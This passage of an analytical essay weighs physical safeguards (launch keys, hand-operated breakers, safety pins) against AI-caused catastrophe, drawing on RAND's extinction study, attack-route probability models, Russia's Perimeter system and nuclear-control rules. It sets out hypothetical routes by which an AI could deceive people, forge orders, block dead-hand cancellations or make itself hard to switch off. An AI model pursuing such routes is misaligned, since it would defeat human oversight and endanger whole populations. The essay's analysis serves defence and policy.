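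The test would therefore need a third question about whether any machine that takes remote instructions can reach the safeguard. At most plants today, none can, and engineers can keep it that way by putting the safeguard behind a locked door or at the top of a ladder. Operators who buy an inspection robot with an arm should recheck their safeguards, starting with the ones on the robot's route.

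## Guarding one action when other routes to harm stay open

Suppose a plant's emergency valve opens only by hand, no robot can reach it, and staff reliably confirm every work order by phone. An AI then cannot get that valve opened, but it may be able to cause just as much harm elsewhere.

In the careful version of the argument about physical triggers, an AI is unable to cause a catastrophe alone only if every way of causing one depends on a guarded part. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that safeguards in general can reduce the risk from one pathway by blocking an essential step, but that any claim about the overall risk requires examining the alternatives.

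### Harms with and without a physical step

Crews have to turn guarded keys to launch a Minuteman missile in the normal way. Burning down a warehouse also takes a physical step, since somebody has to light the fire, but nobody guards every box of matches. Shutting down a bank's payment system may take no physical step, because the system consists of computers that act on messages.

A physical trigger can help prevent the launch, but an AI could hire an arsonist instead, and the trigger would do nothing to stop the arson. A trigger also couldn't block the payment system, because that system has no moving part to hold in place.

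Some harms need both guarded and unguarded steps. Making a biological weapon, for example, takes a lot of laboratory work, and governments restrict access to the most dangerous samples much more tightly than to ordinary equipment.

### Switching off a service that people need

A launch key protects people because a missile is safe until it is launched. A similar key would not protect people who depend on a city's water pumps or a hospital's ventilators, because they are harmed when the machines stop.

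The same safeguard can therefore be right for one danger and useless against another. A hardwired cut-out on a fuel valve still lets a computer close the valve. That is a good design if the danger is a fire, but if the valve supplies a town's heating, an AI could cause harm by closing it in January.

Adding more locks does not solve this. A launch and a hospital's power supply both need every link in a chain to work. Blocking any one link therefore prevents a launch, but a failure at any one link, from the power station to the last substation, can interrupt the hospital's power. An engineer who locks one breaker closed leaves an attacker all the others, and the locked breaker can no longer open to protect the equipment when lightning strikes the line.

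A service can fail on a huge scale without anyone attacking it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. As with the breakers in Ukraine, physical work was needed only for the recovery.

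How much harm an outage does depends largely on how long it lasts and how far it spreads. Communications depend on electricity, deliveries and emergency services depend on communications, and a communications failure can delay power repairs. Sienicki and Sienicki cite models in which failures spread between interdependent networks, but they caution that connections between real networks don't prove that those networks would fail this way. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine lasted about six hours, but a catastrophe would probably take weeks or months without power, and an attacker would have to keep undoing the repairs.

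An AI could also stop doing a job that people had come to depend on, which would not require breaking into anything. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch an AI off, yet hesitate because it has no other way to keep essential work going. Backup systems and staff who still know how to do the work make it easier to switch the AI off.

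### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examines several ways an AI might cause human extinction. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician studied whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and was first author of RAND's paper on hijacked robots, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

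They tried to disprove a hypothesis: "No scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for an AI to kill them all. They tested the hypothesis against nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

The RAND team considered three ways an AI might be involved in nuclear war. A government might give it a role in launch decisions, it might use propaganda about an enemy or false technical data to deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's finding that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

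Vermeer's explanation is mostly about whether anyone would survive a nuclear attack. He writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and they could not irradiate all the usable farmland. Some people would probably live. This reasoning would hold even if every launch key failed, so it is not evidence that the keys work.

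Some are less confident that there would be survivors. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that treats malicious use of AI and nuclear war as unlikely extinction threats this century.

The RAND team took disease more seriously, concluding that a combination of diseases could probably come close to killing everyone. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team could not determine whether such a combination was a likely route to extinction, or rule it out.

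The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to reach them afterwards. It would need human helpers or generally capable robots for the physical work. It would also have to keep itself running, because the power stations and data centres that today's AI depends on would almost certainly shut down as people died.

The team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible disproof of their hypothesis, but they were unsure what an AI would contribute. The AI would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitors.

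From these scenarios, the team identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control of key physical systems, such as the means to launch weapons or manufacture chemicals;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough;
4. the ability to survive and keep acting without people to maintain it.

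The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. Physical triggers make the second harder to get, and persuasion is one way around them. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch more closely for new diseases and invest in AI safety research. The first three would make the world safer whether the danger came from an AI or from people.

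### Why catastrophe is easier than extinction

Vermeer's team deliberately chose extinction, a very high bar. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as a catastrophe. A disease that killed more than 8 billion people, over a thousand times as many, would still not count as extinction if it left 800,000 survivors.

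A catastrophe also would not need everything on RAND's list. An AI that started a nuclear war would not have to outlive the people who maintained it, because the missiles would do their damage within hours. It would not need to intend harm either, because a nuclear war could start by accident, although Vermeer writes that none of his extinction scenarios could. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 came from test software and a faulty computer.

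This difference also makes it hard to compare RAND's findings with the probabilities of doom that AI researchers and executives often quote. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

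In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these dangers, objects that RAND gave no reason in its study why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. The objection is fair, though any such study can cover only the methods its authors think of. When readers asked for a concrete alternative, they were mainly told what an AI could do once it was already in control.

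The Observatory also objects that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that took control by forcing a surrender could cause extinction later.

The comparison leaves out the German army, which was already in the country and could have bombed another city. An AI would need some comparable threat, and physical triggers guard several of the obvious ones. But it might be able to threaten a country by keeping the power off, which could work without moving any guarded part.

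RAND's team also accepted that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill everybody. The team judged the three scenarios separately, so its findings do not show how dangerous they would be together.

### Adding up the routes

Some simple arithmetic shows how much closing one route helps. If an attacker has several independent routes, and route *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that at least one succeeds is

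*P* = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ),

where ∏ means multiplying together the chances that each route fails. Miranda, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs*, use this formula for attacks on the computers of a water treatment plant.

Take five invented routes, each with a 2% chance of success:

*P* = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

If a physical trigger completely closes one of them, then

*P* = 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

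This assumes that the attacker gives up on the closed route and tries no harder elsewhere. If the attacker spreads the spare effort over the other four routes and raises each one's chance to 2.5%, then

*P* = 1 − 0.975⁴ ≈ 9.6%,

and the trigger has made no difference to the total.

That case is pessimistic because effort does not always transfer so well. Skills for breaking into a plant's network, for example, are of little use for bribing a guard. If only half the effort carried over, each remaining route would rise to 2.25% and the total would be about 8.7%.

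The total also treats all harms as equal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a common formula from national security in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, so a route with worse consequences counts for more. Suppose that four of the routes would each kill 1,000 people and the fifth would kill 10 million. The expected number of deaths is the sum of each route's probability times its death toll:

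| Routes open | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All five, at 2% each | 9.6% | about 200,000 |
| All but the worst, at 2.5% each | 9.6% | 100 |
| All but one of the lesser routes, at 2.5% each | 9.6% | about 250,000 |

Closing the worst route cuts the expected deaths by more than 99.9%, even though an attack of some kind is as likely as before. Closing a lesser route raises them, because some of the attacker's effort moves to the worst one. These results depend on the huge gap between the death tolls, but closing the worst route would help even if the gap were smaller. If an attack by that route would kill only 10,000 people, closing it would still reduce the expected deaths from 280 to 100.

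A defender of launch keys only has to show that a nuclear war would be far worse than whatever the AI might do instead, not that the keys make catastrophe unlikely overall. This defence is weaker if another route still open to the AI is about as bad, as an engineered pandemic might be.

Real routes are also rarely independent. If all five succeed or fail together, for example because each depends on whether anybody notices the AI in time, the chance that at least one succeeds could be as low as 2%. Closing one route would then leave that chance unchanged, although it would still prevent the harm from that route.

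A barrier does much more good at a point that every route has to pass. In their model of the water plant, Miranda and colleagues found that fixing a flaw in the outermost firewall left an outside attacker no way to reach the equipment that controls the process. For one device in the plant, they counted 15 routes and calculated a 28% chance of a break-in. However, all 15 routes end by exploiting the same flaw, and they put the chance of that succeeding at only about 4%. If the exploit either works on every route or fails on every route, the true chance of a break-in cannot exceed about 4%.

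By the same reasoning, a physical block on the only pipe out of a tank is better than a block on one of several branches. Likewise, RAND's list is somewhat reassuring about extinction because an AI would need all four items whichever scenario it chose.

### How imperfect barriers still help

Physical steps can be useful even if an AI could eventually get past each of them, because doing so costs money, takes time and gives somebody a chance to notice.

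Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, distinguishes two ways for layers of defence to work. In a blockade, at least one layer has to hold. In a delay strategy, every layer may fail, as long as the defenders find the attacker before the last one does. If attackers need a time *τ* to get past each of *n* defences, and defenders discover them at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of getting through unnoticed is

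*e*^(−*λτn*).

The exponent is the discovery rate multiplied by the total time the attack takes. Suppose defenders discover an intruder after 10 days on average, so *λ* is 0.1 per day. An attack that uses only software and takes one day goes unnoticed with probability *e*^(−0.1), or about 90%. If the attacker also needs three physical steps that take 10 days each, the total is 31 days and the chance falls to *e*^(−3.1), or about 4.5%, even if none of those steps stops the attacker.

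A faster AI does not change this much, because thinking faster does not make the parcels it orders arrive sooner. In Lohn's formula, doubling the attacker's speed cancels out doubling the defenders' detection rate. But if AI helped the defenders double their detection rate while the attack still took 31 days, the chance of the attack going unnoticed would fall from 4.5% to about 0.2%.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn from their failures, so that a defence they have broken stays broken until somebody catches them. In one example, attackers face 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them gets through is less than 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% reduces that chance to about 1 in 100 million.

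Lohn models cyberattacks and assumes that the defences work independently. Some physical steps probably do better than his figures, because a stranger climbing a fence is easier to notice than a wrong password. Others do worse, either because they attract no attention, like a courier with a parcel, or because nobody acts on the alerts, as happened with the key switches at Petro Rabigh. If nobody is watching a step, *λ* is zero and the attacker has unlimited time.

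Delay seems most useful against harms that take a long time to prepare. An AI trying to overheat the planet would have to keep chemical factories running and hide their output, and inspectors would have many chances to find them. Crashing millions of computers might take an AI only an hour. Companies can add some delay to software too. After its 2024 failure, CrowdStrike promised to send the kind of update that caused it to a small group of computers first, so that a fault would show up before the update reached the rest.

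## Whether governments and operators will keep the physical steps

A physical step that slows an attacker also slows the equipment's owners. They face the delay every working day, while the attack may never come, so they always have a reason to remove the step.

### Why people remove physical steps

Civilian operators would remove the physical steps mainly to save money. A post staffed at all hours takes more than four full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40. The Minuteman launch centres have 90 officers on duty at any moment, which at that rate comes to 378 full-time jobs, not counting cover for training and leave. An electricity company can replace most of its round-the-clock posts with motors and a data link. After a few years it may have nobody left who knows how to do the work by hand.

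Trust in software also leads people to drop physical safeguards. AECL left some of the older machines' interlocks off the Therac-25 because it expected the computer to replace them.

Armed forces can afford the staff but worry more about time. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for checking a warning and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. New hypersonic weapons manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them, which cuts the window to under ten minutes.

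Nuclear states also fear that an enemy could kill their leaders first. Launch keys are useless if nobody is alive to give the order. A government can prepare for this by letting more people give the order, or by having a machine pass it on.

*AI and nuclear command control and communications* (2024) warns that fear of falling behind competitors might push the five oldest nuclear powers into a race to put AI into their command systems before anyone has verified its reliability.

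### Russia's Perimeter system

The Soviet Union automated retaliation more than any other country is known to have done. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985. Soviet leaders wanted to be sure they could strike back even if a surprise attack destroyed Moscow.

Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, described to Wired how it worked:

1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis. Otherwise it stays mostly dormant.
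2. Sensors for ground shocks, radiation and air pressure look for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet soil.
3. If they find such signs, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and some time passes without further signs of attack, it shuts itself down.
4. If the links are dead, the system passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

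The officers in the bunker can then launch command rockets, which fly across the country and broadcast the attack order to the remaining missiles. Bruce Blair said that many of those missiles could fire automatically when they received it. If so, Perimeter bypasses the crews at those missiles as well as the top leaders.

Former Soviet officials have disagreed about whether Perimeter can launch without anyone in its bunker. In 1992 Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system that would launch everything automatically once its sensors were triggered. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said the same year that the Soviets had considered automatic triggers and rejected them as too dangerous. More recent accounts mostly support a human role. The journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers who would have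 to decide whether to launch, and the nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig also says the system needs human action to launch. Russia's missile commander confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still operating, but outsiders cannot inspect it.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war by mistake less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true. This is a good argument, since the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were dangerous largely because the people involved had very little time.

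The officers in the bunker would struggle to detect a deception, though. They get their authority only when the links to the General Staff are down, so they cannot call to ask what has happened. A forger would still have to get the system switched on, cut the links and fake several kinds of sensor reading at once, which seems very hard. If an AI succeeded in this deception, it would have acted alone in the wide sense.

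### Proposals for an American equivalent

During the Cold War, the United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but people had to decide to send the orders. It retired the rockets in 1991.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that faster and stealthier weapons might leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack, select a response decided in advance and direct the nuclear forces to carry it out. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said soon afterwards that he wanted AI throughout the military but was hesitant about using it in nuclear command and control.

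The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, has also examined automated retaliation as a possible use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, however, maintains that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's article looks like a counterexample, but they could reply that the president would already have made the decision. In that case, a promise of "human decision" might guarantee little, because a computer could misread a sensor in June and carry out a response the president chose in January.

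Goldstein and Salib expect advanced AI to make such arrangements more tempting. If a rival's AI seemed likely to find and disable a country's weapons, or to kill its president with drones, the country might give more people the authority to launch. It might also build a dead hand that fires automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded cancellation. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, using the prospect of climate damage to deter an attacker. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous and predict them only if a government is sufficiently afraid of domination by another country's AI.

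A dead hand of this kind would reverse the argument about physical triggers, because the human step would be something people had to keep doing to prevent a launch. With a launch key, an AI has to produce a valid order, but here it would only have to stop a message from arriving, which it might do by jamming a radio or crashing a computer, without knowing any codes.

Accidents could have the same result. Suppose that somebody has to send the cancellation once a day, and that it fails to arrive 1 time in 10,000. Over ten years, or 3,650 days, the chance of at least one failure is

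1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 31%.

With a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of a nuclear war that nobody ordered would be about 0.4%, which is still high. Engineers could make the system wait for several missed cancellations before firing, but an attacker who could block one cancellation might be able to block several.

### Singer's case that no government will do it

In June 2026 the defence analyst P. W. Singer argued in AI Frontiers that these fears are misplaced because, for technical, legal and political reasons, no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine.

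There are technical and legal reasons not to give an AI the decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI would have to resist an enemy's attempts to feed it false data, which has proved very difficult, and it would have no data on fighting nuclear wars to learn from. The legal reasons are American law and an agreement between the American and Chinese presidents.

Singer's main argument is political. He argues that leaders have great confidence in their own judgment and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Voters would punish a democratic leader who suggested it, and he cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". He argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a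 nuclear launch. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was for nuclear decisions.

He adds that armed forces buy AI to save time, money or staff, and to find moving targets. Nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners have usually picked in advance, so he sees little for AI to improve.

The technical reasons apply to a machine that would weigh evidence the way a president does. Perimeter needed no training data because it used sensors and a few fixed rules, built with technology from the 1970s and 1980s. A frightened government could build something equally crude today.

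The political reasons are stronger, but they assume there is a leader to decide. Fear of a surprise attack has made leaders give up control before. President Eisenhower secretly authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington, and Soviet leaders, who rarely shared power, accepted a system that could pass their authority to officers in a bunker. These cases count against the claim that leaders never give up control, but they also partly support Singer, because the authority went to people rather than machines. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners looked at a design for a fully automatic version and thought it was crazy.

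Singer's account of hypersonic weapons also weakens his claim that nuclear forces face little pressure to act quickly. He argues that people will make worse decisions with less time to respond, whereas Lowther and McGiffin treated the same problem as a reason to automate. But as NTI points out, it is hard to see why a nuclear war would be better fought at machine speed when the weapons exist mainly to deter one. Automation is also not the only remedy. Submarines can wait before launching, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that a country without missiles in silos would not need to launch on warning.

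Singer is probably right that governments will not soon let an AI choose whether to start a nuclear war. But a government could keep that choice for its leader and still remove the physical steps that come after it. Junior officers turn the keys, so replacing them with a secure data link would not hurt a president's pride. A cheaper missile force with fewer crews would still have a human in charge, but an intruder who forged the president's order would have fewer people to get past. The United States is already replacing much of its old missile equipment with software, and it could make such changes at the same time.

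A government might also keep the keys but let software decide who can reach them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests that AI could improve security by recognising authorised staff, for instance from the way they walk, and by flagging those who have become unreliable. This could help catch a human impostor, but anyone who controlled the software might be able to let one in, so a lock that works without the software would still be worth having.

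### What the rules require

In section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions (text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). Of all the rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring a physical trigger. But Congress did not define a positive human action, and clicking "confirm" on a screen arguably counts as one. The section also sets no penalty and requires no inspections.

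Singer describes section 1638 as calling for a human in the loop, but that phrase does not appear in it. In July 2024, Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues had offered a firmer amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), that would have kept a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" would have extended the requirement beyond launches to warnings and advice. The Pentagon had adopted almost the same wording as policy in 2022, but a later administration can change that policy without asking Congress.

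In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings, five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts had helped make the agreement possible. Brookings argues that the agreement should also cover conventional strikes on an enemy's nuclear weapons, because an AI that ordered one could start a nuclear war without launching a nuclear missile itself.

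On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the resolution asks nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of the use of nuclear weapons. The First Committee had approved it in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the eight opponents. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

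The United States, Britain and France had all promised in 2022 to keep humans in control. Their votes against the resolution suggest that they do not want other countries to supervise that promise, but do not show that they plan to automate their launches.

The pattern continued in 2026. On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over these weapons because of the risks from AI, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend the meeting. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but these weapons are a separate subject from nuclear command.

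Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil and six other countries had wanted to start negotiating rules on machines that kill without human control. The talks work by consensus, so any one country could block this, and activists blamed Russia and the United States. Because the talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, even a strong accord might not affect nuclear launches, though it could matter more for armed drones.

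| Rule | Human decision? | Physical step? | Can anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | Yes, and human action to carry it out | None specified | Congress can question the Pentagon, but other countries cannot check |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Requested, but not binding | No | No |
| Call by the 75 treaty parties, 2026 | Requested, but the nuclear powers were absent | No | No |
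| Geneva decision, 2026 | Not yet | No | There is no rule to verify yet |

### Why a physical part would be easier to check

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* calls any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can photograph a missile silo under construction, but they cannot show what software its computers run. On-site inspectors would do little better, because a government could fairly easily disguise the purpose of its code.

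That objection is weaker for a physical block. An inspector can see whether a safety pin is in a missile, and American and Russian inspectors used to visit each other's bases to count warheads. Two governments could in principle agree to keep pins in some of their missiles and let each other's inspectors check.

Such an agreement would have serious limits. A crew could pull the pins an hour after the inspectors left, so the inspectors would have to return at short notice or leave tamper-evident seals. They would also need to confirm that the pins block the missiles, and few governments would let a rival study the inside of their missiles. Military planners would object, as they do now, that missiles with pins might not survive an attack. Still, the agreement would give inspectors a specific part to check, which a promise to keep a human in the loop does not.

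Verification matters most when a government would gain by breaking its promise. A country that keeps a launch key to prevent accidental launches benefits whether or not its rivals have one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* therefore argues that restraint by individual countries would probably achieve more than treaties. But that restraint could weaken if leaders came to fear a surprise attack more than an accident.

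### Manual backups for the American grid

American lawmakers took note when Ukraine recovered from its 2015 blackout by sending crews to close the breakers by hand. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch proposed a programme to study whether simpler equipment could protect the American grid, and Congress passed it in December 2019 as part of that year's defence act. The law set up a two-year pilot at the national laboratories and authorised about $10 million for it. Energy companies could volunteer to work with the laboratories to find weaknesses in their control systems and evaluate ways of isolating the most critical ones. The law specifically mentioned analog, nondigital and physical controls.

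Congress also wanted this work to produce a national strategy, and the Department of Energy published one in June 2022, based on Cyber-Informed Engineering. The emphasis had moved from fitting old-fashioned backups to teaching engineers to design out the worst consequences of an attack. The broader approach is sensible because a manual backup is only one of several ways to do that, but it made the result harder to measure. There seems to be no public count of how many utilities have added a manual or analog backup because of the programme.

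Neither the law nor the strategy requires a utility to install a physical backup. Utilities would have to pay now to protect against an attack that may never happen, and some of the benefit would go to hospitals, water companies and others who would not share the cost. A regulator could address this by letting utilities recover the cost from customers, or by requiring backups at the most important substations.

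The equipment would also need people to operate it. American grids generally rely more on automation than Ukraine's did in 2015, and a hand-operated breaker is no help if the nearest person who can work it is six hours away. A utility can measure how quickly its crews respond by turning off remote control at a few substations for a day while nothing is wrong.
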